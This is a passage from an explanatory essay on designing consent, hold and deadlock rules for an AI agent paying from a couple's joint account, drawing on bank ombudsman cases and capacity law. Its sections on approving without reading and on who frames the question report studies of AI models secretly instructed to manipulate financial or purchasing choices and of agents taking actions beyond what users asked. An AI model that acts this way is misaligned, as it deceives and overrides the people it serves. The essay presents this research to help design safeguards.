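The third line also protects Tom. If Maya has already taken her £20,000 under last spring's agreement, the request should include that fact, because she may have forgotten it or prefer not to think about it.

Refusing should take no more effort than approving. The two buttons should be the same size, and she should not have to give a reason or answer an "are you sure?" prompt that appears only when she refuses. The gate should also limit how often Tom can repeat a request she has refused, say to once a week unless something has changed, so that he can't wear her down by asking every day.

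She also needs time, so for one-sided payments the gate could wait a day after her approval before sending the money, and let her privately withdraw her approval during that day. The three-day expiry limit would have to allow for this, since an approval given on the last evening would otherwise lapse before the wait ended. Tom's builder would get his money a day later, but that short delay is worthwhile for a £20,000 payment that nobody can easily reverse.

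Nicholls let one solicitor advise a wife and also act for her husband, mainly to save money, as long as their interests didn't conflict. Maya's and Tom's interests already conflict, so her adviser should act for her alone. The agent is a poor substitute for that adviser because it takes instructions from Tom. The adviser needs to confirm to the gate only that the advice took place, and should keep what Maya said confidential.

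### When one partner controls the other's phone

Contacting Maya separately doesn't help if Tom reads her messages. He may know her passcode, keep a tablet that shows her notifications, or stand next to her while she responds. The UK Supreme Court cited a report by the Financial Conduct Authority, a British regulator, suggesting that up to one in six women in the UK have experienced financial abuse by a current or former partner. Simler pointed out that men can be victims too.

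A fingerprint scan shows that Maya touched the phone, but not who else was in the room. Sending more messages doesn't help, because they all go to the same phone. Asking "Is anyone pressuring you?" may make things worse if Tom sees it first, because Maya will have to say no and he will know that the agent suspects him.

An in-person meeting without Tom is harder for him to control. Maya and Tom should each name an adviser when they set up the agent, and neither should be able to change the other's choice. The gate could also show Tom only that a payment lacks approval, not whether Maya refused, withdrew or hasn't answered. She could then approve in front of him and withdraw an hour later from a friend's phone or through her adviser. He would probably guess before long, so this gives her time more than it keeps her safe.

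No procedure can fully ensure that consent is informed and free. The House of Lords accepted that only a ban on such guarantees would fully protect wives, because nobody can regulate what a couple say to each other in private. If two people no longer trust each other, dividing their savings into separate accounts while they can still agree to do so protects them better than any approval screen.

### Mental capacity

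The *Etridge* procedure is meant for "adult persons of competent mind", a phrase Nicholls quoted from an older judgment. Maya might lose that competence permanently through dementia, or for a week through a severe infection, but her phone would still accept her fingerprint.

The Mental Capacity Act 2005, the statute behind the lasting powers of attorney described earlier, tests capacity for one decision at a time. The person must be able to understand the relevant information, remember it long enough to decide, weigh it up and communicate a choice. If an impairment of the mind or brain leaves her unable to do any one of these, she lacks capacity for that decision. She might be able to decide about a £900 boiler but not about remortgaging the house. The Act presumes that adults have capacity, and an unwise choice doesn't by itself prove that they lack it.

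Software shouldn't try to make this judgment. The gate could ask Maya whose home the builder will be working on, and a wrong answer would be a good reason to stop. But she may have just skimmed the request, and even a right answer would show only that she understood that one fact. If she asks the same question five times in an hour, or approves a payment she has just refused and doesn't seem to remember refusing it, the agent should pause the request and bring in her adviser, who can arrange a proper assessment.

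The gate should give no weight to Tom's claim that Maya "isn't well enough to decide", because otherwise he could remove her veto by describing her as confused. Her own attorney should take over as approver only if there is a registered power of attorney and evidence that she either can't make the decision or wants the attorney to make it.

### Approving without reading

The most common failure is probably that a capable person under no pressure approves something she hasn't read. In Anthropic's test of its programming agent, described earlier, paid testers missed most of the dangerous commands, while an automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. However, Anthropic was arguing for turning that check on by default, and the testers had little to lose by being careless because they weren't working on their own projects.

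Automated checks may well help with forged invoices too, but they can't replace Maya. Although software can recognise a command that deletes a database, it can't determine from the payment whether she wants Tom to have the money.

Software professionals describe their own habits more favorably than the test would suggest. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) surveyed 107 of them about agents' permission requests, and 47.7% said they read the requests carefully. About a third said they skimmed, and a fifth said they approved by default. A third also said they had become less careful over time.

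The evidence closest to a household setting comes from *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), in which 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of emails, travel and purchases. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading recent bank transactions. Participants who had to approve every action let through 40.3% of these seven. Some were fairly harmless, such as a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which 88% of this group approved. But about a third approved the lounge pass, and about a third let the agent read the bank transactions.

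Another group first wrote their own rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. When their rules required them to review an action they hadn't requested, they approved it 66.8% of the time. The lounge pass got through 61% of the time, yet they still felt in control. The two groups aren't perfectly comparable, because Yan didn't assign everyone at random and people with stricter rules never saw some of the requests. It is also unclear why writing rules would make people more lenient, though perhaps they felt they had already been careful enough.

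"Both must approve" is an "ask" rule. It protects Maya only if she pays attention when she is asked, so the couple should settle what they can in advance. If their rule table had included "up to £20,000 each for new housing, once, and nothing more for either person's own home", the gate could have applied last spring's agreement directly. It would then allow or block Tom's payment regardless of Maya's mood or how closely she reads.

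For the requests that remain, the content of the screen strongly affects what people approve. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) compared several ways of presenting an agent's request. With a conventional prompt, people approved 55.0% of unsafe requests. Adding a log of the agent's earlier steps reduced that to 32.5%. Organizing the same facts around the consequences reduced it to 24.2%, though this last drop was small enough to be due to chance. Approval of legitimate requests also fell, from 91.7% to 85.8%.

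Many prompts leave out the consequences. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and identified 31 in which the approval prompt was uninformative, typically because it showed a command but not what the command would do. A prompt for a bank transfer can be just as unclear. Maya would learn very little from "Harlow Building Ltd, £20,000, ref. 0417", but most of what she needs from "£20,000 from your joint savings for work on Tom's flat, leaving £40,000". Even so, people in the best condition of that experiment approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests, which is a good reason to keep the human adviser for large sums.

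### When the agent frames the question

The agent is an awkward choice to word the request to Maya, because Tom has told it to get the builder paid. If its developer also rewards it for finishing tasks, training will favour whatever wording gets approvals. For example, "Your builder is holding a slot for you and needs the deposit today. Shall I go ahead?" could be entirely true but omit whose flat it is.

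AI models can shift people's financial choices in conversation. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. In the finance experiments, participants divided an imaginary sum (£1,000 in the British version) between a steady fund and a risky one. Some then talked to Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had secret instructions to promote one of the funds, while others read cards slanted in the same way. The conversations reversed more people's preferences than the cards did, and also made people more willing to stake a small bonus they believed was real.

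The researchers told the model either to use manipulative tactics or to pursue the same goal without deceiving anyone or making things up. The two versions did not differ significantly in reversing people's preferences or getting them to stake the bonus. Telling an agent to be honest therefore doesn't make it neutral if it still has an outcome to achieve. The results varied by subject and country, and in the health experiments the model told not to deceive was sometimes less persuasive than the cards.

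A similar effect appears in shopping. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), 2,012 regular e-book readers chose a book to keep, some with help from a chat model instructed to nudge them towards sponsored titles. The nudging substantially increased the share who picked a sponsored book compared with ordinary search results, according to the summary in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026). Readers were not significantly less likely to keep the book when offered a dollar instead, so they may have been happy enough with it. Maya has more at stake than a reader choosing a free e-book, and might be more careful. None of these experiments had an agent ask one co-owner to release money to another.

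The safest course is not to let the agent word the consent request. The gate can instead fill in a fixed form that the couple approved when they wrote the rule table. The form always lists the payee, the purpose, the balance afterwards and the choices in the same order. If Maya has questions, a separate assistant that takes no instructions from Tom can answer them from the quote and the couple's agreements. This assistant shouldn't bring up the payment again after she has responded to the request.

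Developers should test the form on people before they release it, with both bad requests and good ones.

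## Placing a hold when a dispute appears

Maya can refuse a payment only if the approval rule requires her approval. Suppose she and Tom never wrote a rule table, and their agent pays whenever either of them tells it to. That works well until they fall out. Maya then needs a *hold*, a temporary stop on transfers while a dispute is open, and she must be able to start it without Tom's consent.

British banks' contracts let them restrict a joint account when its holders are in dispute. Santander's terms, quoted in the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-4730583*, let each holder use the account alone until one of them reports a dispute. The bank may then require everyone's approval, cancel cards and stop either holder from making online payments alone. HSBC's terms, quoted in the Ombudsman's *DRN-1979518*, let the bank treat the report as cancelling each holder's authority to act for both. In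 effect, a hold changes the account from either-to-sign to both-to-sign. A payment gate with this kind of hold would still pay for the boiler if both holders approved, whereas an agent that obeys neither of them would not.

The Financial Ombudsman Service settles customers' complaints against UK financial firms. Its ombudsmen decide what is fair in a single complaint, usually without hearing from the other account holder, and can't tell a bank to change its procedures. Their decisions are good evidence of what a bank should do once it knows about a dispute, but not of how often holds go wrong, because only unhappy customers complain.

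### What counts as notice

A bank that doesn't know about a dispute can normally pay either holder of a joint account. In *Complainant's funds drained from joint bank account by ex-partner*, a case from the Channel Islands Financial Ombudsman (CIFO), a woman believed that missing identity documents had locked a joint account containing about £52,000. Her ex-partner withdrew all of it. The bank didn't have to repay her because nobody had told it that the couple were in dispute. Lawley (2025), in *DRN-5741897*, likewise found that Halifax had no reason to freeze an account when the customer hadn't reported a problem.

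A phone call can be enough to tell the bank about a dispute. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-3665246*, Bank of Scotland blocked a man's joint account after his ex-partner rang. The ombudsman thought the block was fair, although branch staff kept telling the man it was a mistake.

Hints of a dispute are harder to deal with. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5903953*, a man who had just separated gave Nationwide his new address, and his wife later withdrew about £17,500 from their joint savings. He said he had mentioned the separation, but Nationwide disputed that he had. The ombudsman couldn't tell who was right, but awarded him £250 because staff had missed an obvious chance to ask why only one of the couple was moving. In the Banking Ombudsman Scheme's *Bank failed to follow its own policy when blocking joint account* (2025), a New Zealand bank made the opposite mistake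 by freezing a couple's home-loan account when it learned they had divorced, without asking whether they disagreed about the account.

An agent will pick up more hints of a dispute than a bank because people talk to it. If Maya mentions that she has moved out, the agent should ask her privately whether she wants to stop payments, and tell her what Tom could do if she doesn't. NatWest didn't give a customer that warning in the Financial Ombudsman Service decision *DRN-5797118*. The bank said she had declined to register a dispute until she had spoken to her solicitor. She knew she couldn't remove her ex-partner from the joint account without his consent, but the bank hadn't made it clear that he could close it without hers. He closed it, and she had to set up her many direct debits again elsewhere. The ombudsman awarded her £300.

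Someone acting for a co-owner, such as an attorney or a deceased co-owner's executor, should also be able to give notice, but people with no remaining claim should not. In the Banking Ombudsman Scheme's *Bank froze accounts longer than justified* (2024), former officers of a society kept its accounts frozen after they had lost any right to act for it. When the bank finally gave them a month to claim an interest in the money, they made no claim.

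The gate can accept weaker proof of identity for a notice than for an approval, because a forged notice can only delay a transfer. Maya should therefore be able to start a hold from a friend's phone or through her adviser. American cheque law also makes it easier to stop a payment than to approve one. If a company's cheques need several signatures, any one signer can stop a cheque, according to the official comment that the D.C. Council publishes.

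### Stopping payments before the paperwork

In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-4107469*, decided in 2023, a man in dispute with his ex-partner asked Santander to change their joint savings account from either-to-sign to both-to-sign. While the bank was processing his request, she moved about £75,000 to their joint current account and from there to her own.

Santander said it had followed its procedures. The ombudsman, Charlie Newton, said the bank was "on notice of the dispute" and should have stopped both the man and his ex-partner from withdrawing anything. But Newton didn't order a refund. The ex-partner hadn't taken part in the complaint, and a refund would have meant deciding that the man had a better right to the money than she did, which was a question for a court. Santander paid the man £200, less than 0.3% of what had left the account.

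Santander also failed to act in the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-6311356*, from 2026. A court had appointed a man as one of his mother's deputies, who manage her money for her. In March 2025 he told the bank he was worried that her ex-partner would take money from their joint account. An adviser wrongly assured him that nobody could use it unless everyone agreed, and in May £20,000 left the account over two days. The ombudsman, Laura Davies, thought the bank could have blocked the account when the son reported the dispute, which might have let the two sides settle who owned the money while it was still there. She awarded £600 for the distress and for the added difficulty of disputing money that had already gone, but nothing towards the £20,000.

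Nationwide did have to make a refund in the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5945188*. A customer asked it to block his joint accounts in 2019, during his divorce. It blocked the current account but missed a savings account that held £71 and that he believed was his alone. He later saved for his retirement in that account, and in 2025 his ex-wife withdrew £8,000. The ombudsman ordered Nationwide to repay the £8,000 with interest, plus £500, because he would never have paid money in if he had known she could take it out. It probably helped his case that the divorce settlement was long over and that every deposit since 2017 had come from his own account.

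Maya and Tom's savings dispute is much more like the Santander cases. If the hold fails, Maya can't count on compensation to replace the money, so the gate should stop outgoing transfers as soon as it receives her notice and process any forms afterwards. The decisions support acting promptly on notice, but it is an inference from them that software should do so within seconds.

### The same hold for both people

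A hold that bound only Tom would let Maya empty the account. In *DRN-1979518*, a man believed that HSBC had blocked his ex-partner from their joint account while leaving him free to use it. The Financial Ombudsman Service found this unlikely, because he could then have taken everything or run up an overdraft that she would also have owed.

HSBC treated two joint account holders differently in the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5710430*. In July 2020, a wife moved about £3,000 out of the account after an argument and put £500 back for bills. Her husband, who had received £8,000 from the account a week earlier, told the bank that she had disappeared and drained the account, and that he was worried about her mental health. HSBC recorded her as mentally incapable and froze the account without contacting her. It then lifted the freeze so that he could move the last £623.22 to a new account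 of his own, and froze the joint account again.

The ombudsman, Caroline Davies, considered the freeze a responsible precaution, since there was clearly a dispute. But she thought HSBC should have tried to get the wife's side of the story and asked for evidence about her health. By lifting the freeze for the husband, HSBC had let him do what he was accusing his wife of doing. HSBC had to apologise and pay her £300.

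Equal treatment can also hurt the person who asked for the hold. In *DRN-4730583*, a man told Santander that a relative had taken a large sum from their joint account, which was meant to pay for storing another family member's belongings. The bank then wouldn't let him withdraw the rest either, and he paid the storage bills himself. The Financial Ombudsman Service rejected his complaint.

Both holders normally have to agree before a bank lifts a hold. NatWest applied this rule in the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-3522369*. *Relationship breakdowns and banking*, from New Zealand's Banking Ombudsman Scheme, adds that a court order may be necessary if they can't agree. The gate should also require both holders to agree, even when the person who placed the hold wants to lift it. Otherwise, Maya could freeze the account, wait until Tom stopped watching it, then lift the hold and take the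 money. The agent shouldn't be able to lift the hold for anyone, because Tom could try to persuade it to.

Tom should hear about the hold immediately after it starts, but not before, because earlier notice would give him time to move the money. According to the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-4633076*, Royal Bank of Scotland should have told a husband about a freeze straight away, since its own terms said it usually would. In the Service's *DRN-5821602*, NatWest had a policy of not telling the other holder, and a man discovered by chance that it had frozen his joint account two weeks earlier.

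### Which money and which bills

A hold should cover all the disputed money and nothing else. Nationwide's hold was too narrow because it missed the savings account. In the Banking Ombudsman Scheme's *Woman's account caught up in blocked joint accounts* (2015), a New Zealand bank's hold was too wide. Jamie asked the bank to block the accounts he shared with his former partner, Ana, and the bank also blocked an account that he had permission to use but only she owned. The scheme found that the bank was right to block the joint accounts but should have left Ana's open. Blocking her account had left her in financial difficulty, and she accepted NZ$500.

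A hold can sometimes extend to another account that disputed money has moved into. The Banking Ombudsman Scheme's *Bank too slow to unfreeze accounts after receiving information about dispute* (2025) describes a company director who had paid himself NZ$2,000 that his fellow directors disputed. His bank could freeze the two accounts the money had passed through, but not a third, unrelated account. Maya and Tom's gate can't place holds on accounts it doesn't manage, so the couple should list every shared account when they set it up.

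Banks differ in how they handle bills during a dispute. NatWest says existing standing orders and direct debits can continue. Royal Bank of Scotland checks direct debits by hand, and the husband in *DRN-4633076* missed three of them after the bank told him they would go out as normal. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-3389608*, Lloyds froze a business partnership's account after one of two brothers died, and offered to pay wages and suppliers only if the surviving brother and the estate both confirmed each payment. First Direct's *Separation and your banking* warns that a freeze may affect mortgage payments.

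These cases show that essential payments can continue, but not that a bank must allow them. The better model is a court order that applies automatically in Californian divorces. Under the Family Code, as FindLaw reproduces it, neither spouse may dispose of property without the other's written consent or a court's permission, except in the usual course of business or "for the necessities of life". Each must also give the other five business days' notice of any extraordinary expense.

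A loose exception to the hold, such as "necessities", would leave the agent to decide what is necessary. The gate needs a list of allowed payments, with fixed payees and amounts, that both people approved before the dispute.

| During a hold | What the gate does |
|---|---|
| Mortgage, energy and insurance bills already on the list | Pays them, up to the usual amount |
| Any other payment, including one that either could approve before | Requires both |
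| Approvals given before the hold but not yet used | Cancels them |
| New payees, new approvers or closing the account | Requires both |
| Money coming in | Accepts it, and warns both that they may not be able to withdraw it |

According to the Banking Ombudsman Scheme, holders of a frozen joint account may be unable to withdraw wages paid into it, even if they can prove whose wages they are. The agent should therefore remind each holder to have their pay sent elsewhere.

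### Ten minutes before the payment

Suppose Tom has scheduled the £20,000 payment for 10:00 on Monday 7 December, and Maya finds out and objects at 09:50. If the gate has kept the payment in its own queue, she can still stop it. She taps "stop payments", and the hold starts without asking her for a reason. The gate notifies Tom and, because of the hold, doesn't send the payment at 10:00. It should check for a hold in the same step that sends the payment, so that a hold can't arrive between the check and the payment.

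If the agent gave the bank a future-dated order on Friday, Maya is too late to insist on stopping it. *The Payment Services Regulations 2017* let customers cancel such an order until the end of the business day before the agreed date, which here was Friday. If the agent used an outside payment firm through open banking, that right ended when the payer consented to the payment. After that, the order can be cancelled only if the bank or payment firm agrees. The US rule for preauthorised transfers, published in the eCFR, requires customers to give notice at least three business days ahead. The agent should therefore never submit a large payment to the bank in advance.

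If the money had left at 09:40, the result would depend on where it went. The husband in *DRN-4633076* moved £24,182, two months' salary, to his own account on the morning his wife reported their dispute, apparently before she called. Both accounts were at Royal Bank of Scotland, which reversed the transfer. The Financial Ombudsman Service accepted this as a way of restoring the joint account to its position at the start of the day. Royal Bank of Scotland said that if the husband's account had been at another bank, it could have asked that bank to return the money. Tom's builder would probably object to returning the money, because he has his own claim to be paid.

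Maya should also ring her bank at 09:50, since the gate's hold doesn't stop Tom from paying by hand.

### The case against easy holds

A false notice takes seconds to send and can leave the other person unable to pay the rent. The husband whose transfer the bank reversed had already spent some of the money, so he went overdrawn and shops declined his card. The surviving brother in the Lloyds case couldn't use the firm's £103,000 for about a year, and the Financial Ombudsman Service found that nearly 10 months of that was unjustified. He struggled to pay suppliers, borrowed from his mother and became ill with stress. Lloyds had to pay him £4,000, plus £1,440 towards his legal costs.

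The person who objects may also have a much weaker claim to the money. RNZ's *Mum awarded $10,000 after son blocks her access to money* (2026) describes a New Zealand woman with limited English who deposited NZ$500,000 from the sale of a property. At 84, she asked her bank to add her son to the account to help her, and it made him a joint owner. When she later tried to move the remaining money into her own account, he objected and the bank put a hold on it. The ombudsman recommended that she receive NZ$10,000 because the bank hadn't properly explained joint ownership to her. She might still have to go to court to get her money.

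Some US states make it much harder to freeze a deposit. In California, according to FindLaw, a bank must disregard a notice that merely says someone else claims a customer's money. If the claimant swears that the customer is holding the money on their behalf and is about to misappropriate it, the bank stops payment for at most three court days. A longer hold needs a court order. The Louisiana State Legislature's *Adverse claims to deposit; procedure, indemnifying bond* (1984) and the Michigan Legislature's *Adverse Claim to Bank Deposit* (1925) generally require either a court order or a bond that covers the bank's losses.

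These laws mainly deal with outsiders who claim money held in someone else's name, whereas Maya is a joint holder. Requiring a bond would also favour whichever partner had more money of their own, and she couldn't get a court order in ten minutes.

How easy it should be to place a hold depends on what the hold stops. Suppose a wrongful £20,000 payment would cost Maya her half, £10,000, and blocking a rightful one would cost Tom £500. The hold does more good than harm if at least 4.8% of such objections are justified (500 ÷ 10,500). Now suppose Tom pays his £1,000 monthly rent from the joint account. If a wrongful payment would cost Maya £500, but a missed one would cost Tom £2,000 in fees and trouble with his landlord, 80% of objections would have to be justified (2,000 ÷ 2,500). Easy holds therefore make sense for large, unusual transfers, and regular housing costs belong on the list of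 exempt bills. The share of justified objections can also change, since people may make more false ones if they find there is no penalty.

The couple could make false notices riskier without slowing down honest ones. Under American cheque law, a spoken order to stop a cheque works once the bank has had a reasonable chance to act, but lapses after 14 days without written confirmation, according to the D.C. Council's comment. Maya's tap could likewise start a hold that lasts three working days. To extend it, she would have to sign a statement, through her adviser if she preferred, saying which transfer she disputes and why. Tom could use a false statement against her in court. If she signed nothing, the hold would end unless Tom had asked to keep it.

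## Getting out of deadlock and limiting delay

A hold keeps the £60,000 in the account but doesn't settle what should happen to it. If Maya and Tom must both agree to end the hold and can't agree on any use of the savings, the money could sit there for years. That delay may suit one of them much better than the other. If Maya lives in the house they still own while Tom pays rent elsewhere, each month without a decision costs him money, and she gets what she wants by doing nothing, even though nobody has decided that she is right.

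### Heller's empty shops

Property can go to waste when too many people can block its use. Heller (1998), in *The Tragedy of the Anticommons*, took his main example from Moscow after the fall of communism, where many shops stood empty while traders sold goods from kiosks on the pavement. In a *commons*, such as an open pasture, nobody can exclude anyone else, so people overuse it. Heller called the reverse an *anticommons*, where many people each have a right to exclude the others and the property is underused because a user needs all of them to agree.

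Heller identified 13 official and semi-official bodies with a say over commercial property in Russia. He also noted that ordinary private flats passed quickly to their residents, but flats where several families shared a kitchen and bathroom took much longer to become single homes again.

Sawers, in *Reevaluating the Evidence for Anticommons in Transition Russia* (2010), found almost no evidence that vetoes had left the shops empty, and nobody had measured how many were empty. Street traders also outnumber shops in most poor countries, few of which have Moscow's overlapping property rights. Sawers thought other causes better explained why traders used kiosks. Credit was scarce, and a kiosk costs less than a shop. Taxes, corrupt officials and organised crime also gave traders a reason to stay small.

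The criticism damages Heller's example more than his logic, because a deal that needs 13 consents is still harder to make than one that needs two. But Sawers is right that counting vetoes doesn't explain why property is idle, and that the wrong diagnosis leads to the wrong remedy. The same is true of a joint account. Mediation is useless if Maya is unconscious in hospital, and giving her vote to somebody else after she has refused just takes away her say.

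| Why Maya's approval is missing | What can help | How Tom could misuse it |
|---|---|---|
| She can't answer | A person she chose answers for her | He says she is dead or confused |
| She doesn't answer | Reminders, her deputy, or a rule the couple agreed earlier | He sends the request when she won't see it |
| She refuses | Part payment, escrow, mediation, a neutral decision-maker or a court | He treats her refusal as silence or illness |

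The payment gate can distinguish a refusal from silence, but it can't determine whether a silent person is ill, on a plane or ignoring Tom. If she hasn't answered after a day or two, the gate should contact the deputy she named, who can phone her or knock on her door.

### When an approver can't answer

If Maya has only lost her key, she can use a spare that she controls, and nobody has to replace her. If she has lost mental capacity, her attorney takes her place. If she has died and her share doesn't pass to Tom, her executor should take her place. The gate needs evidence of her incapacity or death, and that evidence may come from someone who wants to remove her from the decision.

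In 1976, relatives of Lal Bihari, a farmer in northern India, bribed an official to record him as dead so they could take the land he had inherited. He told DW, the German broadcaster, that he organised mock funeral processions and kidnapped a nephew in the hope that the police would write his name in a report. The authorities restored his status and his land in 1994. An association he founded for people in the same position has gained more than 20,000 members. According to Open, an Indian magazine, the victims have usually been away from their village. Their absence made it easier to record them falsely as dead, and absence also makes a co-owner's silence easier to mistake for death.

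The gate should therefore write to Maya at every address it has before it replaces her, wait perhaps two weeks, and cancel the replacement at once if she replies. Her signed answer should count for more than a certificate. But Tom could use her phone to answer for her after she dies, so her deputy should also be able to report her death.

A finding of incapacity is easier to dispute than a death, and it can come at a convenient time. In the California Court of Appeal's *Sterling v. Sterling* (2015), Donald Sterling and his wife Rochelle were the two trustees of a family trust that owned the Los Angeles Clippers basketball team. After the league banned him for life over racist remarks, he told her to sell the team. She found a buyer at $2 billion, $400 million more than the next-highest offer. He praised the deal but then refused to sign it.

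Under the trust's terms, a trustee lost his position if two doctors who regularly assess capacity, and who were unrelated to any trustee or beneficiary, examined him and certified in writing that he was incapacitated. Rochelle had two such opinions and removed Donald, which left her as sole trustee. After eight days of evidence, a court found that he had taken part in the examinations willingly and that she had no secret plan to remove him, and it told her to complete the sale. The sale closed 75 days after she signed the preliminary agreement. Donald appealed and lost. Winning would not have reversed the sale, because under California law a sale made under such an order remains valid whatever happens on appeal.

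The outcome was probably right, given the medical evidence and the price. But the clause gave the whole decision to the spouse whose deal he was blocking. Journal of Accountancy's *Boilerplate trust clauses* concludes from the case that people should consider in advance whether an estranged spouse should become sole trustee. If Maya's vote passed to her attorney instead when she became incapacitated, Tom would gain much less from proving her incapacity.

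Maya would also need a chance to contest a finding of incapacity. Coblentz's *When Capacity Becomes a Catch-22* (2026), an article by a law firm, criticises another Californian case, *Herren v. George S.* (2025). One of George's children, relying on letters from two medical professionals, said he could no longer manage his large trust. Another child said she was being kept from him, and a lawyer said George had hired her to argue that he was capable. The trust expressly allowed him to challenge a finding of incapacity, yet the trial court ruled without hearing from him. Because a right to object is of little use if the finding itself prevents the person from using it, the gate should let Maya object through anyone she chooses and hold large payments until someone independent has spoken to her.

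### When an approver doesn't answer

The simplest rule treats no answer as a refusal. It protects Maya if she never saw the request, but it also lets her block a payment without saying that she objects or why. The opposite rule treats no answer as consent once a deadline passes. Tom's payments then go through unless Maya objects in time, so she has to keep watching for them.

English contract law generally refuses to treat silence as agreement. In *Felthouse v Bindley* (1862), a man wrote to his nephew that he would consider the nephew's horse his own if he heard nothing more. The court held that the uncle couldn't force a sale on his nephew by treating his silence as acceptance.

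Silence is especially weak evidence of consent when nobody can show that the request arrived. Build Finance was a cryptocurrency project whose token holders voted on how to use its funds. In February 2022, someone proposed taking control of the tokens and the treasury. The proposal failed after an automated message alerted the other holders and a moderator urged them to vote against it. The same person then moved some tokens to a new account and tried again, and this time the alert didn't go out. *Who Controls a DAO?* reports that the second proposal passed after 24 hours of voting, with votes from less than 5% of the tokens and none against. The project lost about $470,000, according to The Block's *Build Finance DAO suffers 'hostile governance takeover,' loses $470,000* (2022).

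The attacker's two attempts differed mainly in whether the others heard about them. This is only one case, but it suggests that each person's deadline should start when the request reaches them, not when Tom sends it. Maya could then keep her deadline from starting by switching off her phone, so if the request hasn't reached her after a day, the gate should send it to her deputy and start the deadline when the deputy receives it.

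Silence is also poor evidence if the deadline is short, if Maya is ill, or if Tom controls her phone. For a payment that benefits only Tom, the gate should always wait for an actual yes. A silence rule is easier to defend for a shared bill that the couple expected when they wrote their rule table. Maya's consent to that payment is her earlier approval of the rule. The gate's record should therefore show that it paid under the rule and received no objection, not that she approved the bill.

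### Timelocks

A *timelock* delays an approved transfer for a fixed period so that people have time to object. OpenZeppelin's *Timelock Controller*, a guide to ready-made blockchain code, says the delay lets users who disagree with a decision leave before it takes effect. The timelock program runs the transaction itself, so the guide advises putting the money under the program's control. If Tom could still pay from the account directly, he could skip the wait.

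In OpenZeppelin's *Timelock*, a version for another blockchain, a proposer schedules an action, an executor carries it out after the minimum delay, and a canceller can stop it before then. In *ERC-8306*, a draft standard, cancellations take effect immediately because a delayed cancellation could come too late. Only the person who started the action or an authorised canceller can cancel it.

For a shared account, it matters most who can cancel a payment. Suppose either partner can schedule a payment of up to £2,000 to a new payee, with a three-day wait during which either can cancel it. Maya can still block a payment her partner schedules, but she has to cancel it within the three days rather than just withhold her approval. If cancelling took both of them, she would know about the payment but couldn't stop it alone.

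A timelock is also useful after both parties have approved, because one of them may then discover a lie or a false invoice. Drift, the trading platform robbed in 2026, had no timelock, and BlockSec argues that one would have given people a chance to notice and block the change of control. The delay should be longer for larger sums and for changes to the rule table, where waiting a few days rarely does harm. Delaying an urgent bill may only cause a penalty.

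### A tax bill due on Friday

Suppose a £6,000 tax bill arrives for a flat that Maya and Tom rent out. It is due on Friday 18 December 2026, and paying late adds a 5% penalty, or £300. On Monday, Tom asks the agent to pay it from the joint savings. By Thursday, Maya hasn't answered. The figures are invented, and we assume that if they both owe the tax, the tax office can collect all of it from either of them.

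| What the gate does | If both owe the tax | If only Tom owes it |
|---|---|---|
| Waits for Maya | They owe another £300, and the tax office may pursue Tom for everything | Maya keeps her £3,000 |
| Pays on Friday | They avoid the penalty | Maya loses £3,000 unless Tom repays her |

If both owe the tax, waiting favours Maya, because Tom will probably pay the £6,000 himself to avoid the penalty, in effect lending her £3,000 without interest. If only Tom owes it, paying it from the shared money favours him. The agent can't avoid helping one of them by leaving the money where it is.

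Let q be the chance that Maya would have had good grounds to object, P the cost of wrongly failing to pay, and L her loss if the payment turns out to be wrong. The expected cost of paying is q × L, and the expected cost of waiting is (1 − q) × P. Paying is cheaper when:

q < P ÷ (P + L)

With P at £300 and L at £3,000, the gate should pay if q is below about 9%. If the only risk is that they have already paid the bill, the tax office should refund the second payment. Maya's loss, L, might then be £100 of inconvenience, and paying would be better as long as q is below 75%.

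The agent shouldn't estimate q from what Tom tells it. The couple can keep q low by writing a narrow rule in advance. The rule would let the agent pay a tax bill that names them both, up to £8,000 and directly to the tax office's listed account, unless one of them objects by noon on the day before the bill is due. The gate would send the bill to Maya on Monday, try a second address on Tuesday and contact her deputy on Wednesday. At noon on Thursday, if nobody had objected, it would prepare the payment for Friday.

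If they never wrote such a rule, Tom could ask the tax office for more time, or pay the bill himself and claim Maya's half later. They could also have agreed to charge an uncertain bill to whoever asked to pay it. The gate would then pay the £6,000 on time and deduct it all from Tom's share of the savings, and Maya would take on half if she later accepted the bill. This works only if they agree that at least £6,000 of the savings is his.

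Writing an emergency rule during the emergency is risky because the people present will write it. On 19 June 2022, users of Solend, a cryptocurrency lending service, voted to take control of its largest account. Fortune's *Solana DeFi platform votes to control whale account via emergency powers* (2022) reports that they feared a forced sale of about $20 million in cryptocurrency if prices fell further. They cancelled the plan in a second vote the next day. Their fear may well have been reasonable, but the account's owner had never agreed to give them that power.

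### When an approver refuses

Reminders and replacement approvers don't help if Maya has read the request and said no. The couple then need to settle the disagreement, and they should try the simplest methods first.

The easiest way out of a deadlock is to pay whatever the parties don't dispute. Maya might accept that Tom is entitled to £12,000 of the £20,000. The gate should let her approve that sum alone, with a note that she hasn't conceded the other £8,000. Without the note, she might refuse everything for fear that a partial yes would count against her later. The smaller payment might be enough of a deposit for the builder to start work, and it would leave less than half the original sum in dispute.

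They could put the disputed £8,000 into *escrow*, where a neutral third party holds it until a stated event. This reassures the builder that the money exists and reassures Maya that Tom can't spend it. The third party will charge a fee. If the escrow agreement allows release only when both agree, they may end up deadlocked over the release instead. The agreement should also allow release on a court's order or a named person's decision, and set a deadline for one of them to start that process.

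In mediation, a neutral person helps both sides look for a deal but can't impose one, and nothing changes until both sign. Since May 2024, the county courts in England and Wales have required a free one-hour telephone mediation in most money claims up to £10,000, so the £8,000 dispute would probably qualify if Tom sued. For a larger sum, they would normally have to pay a mediator. Mediation works better when each side wants something different, such as one the savings and the other the car, than when they disagree about whether a signature is forged.

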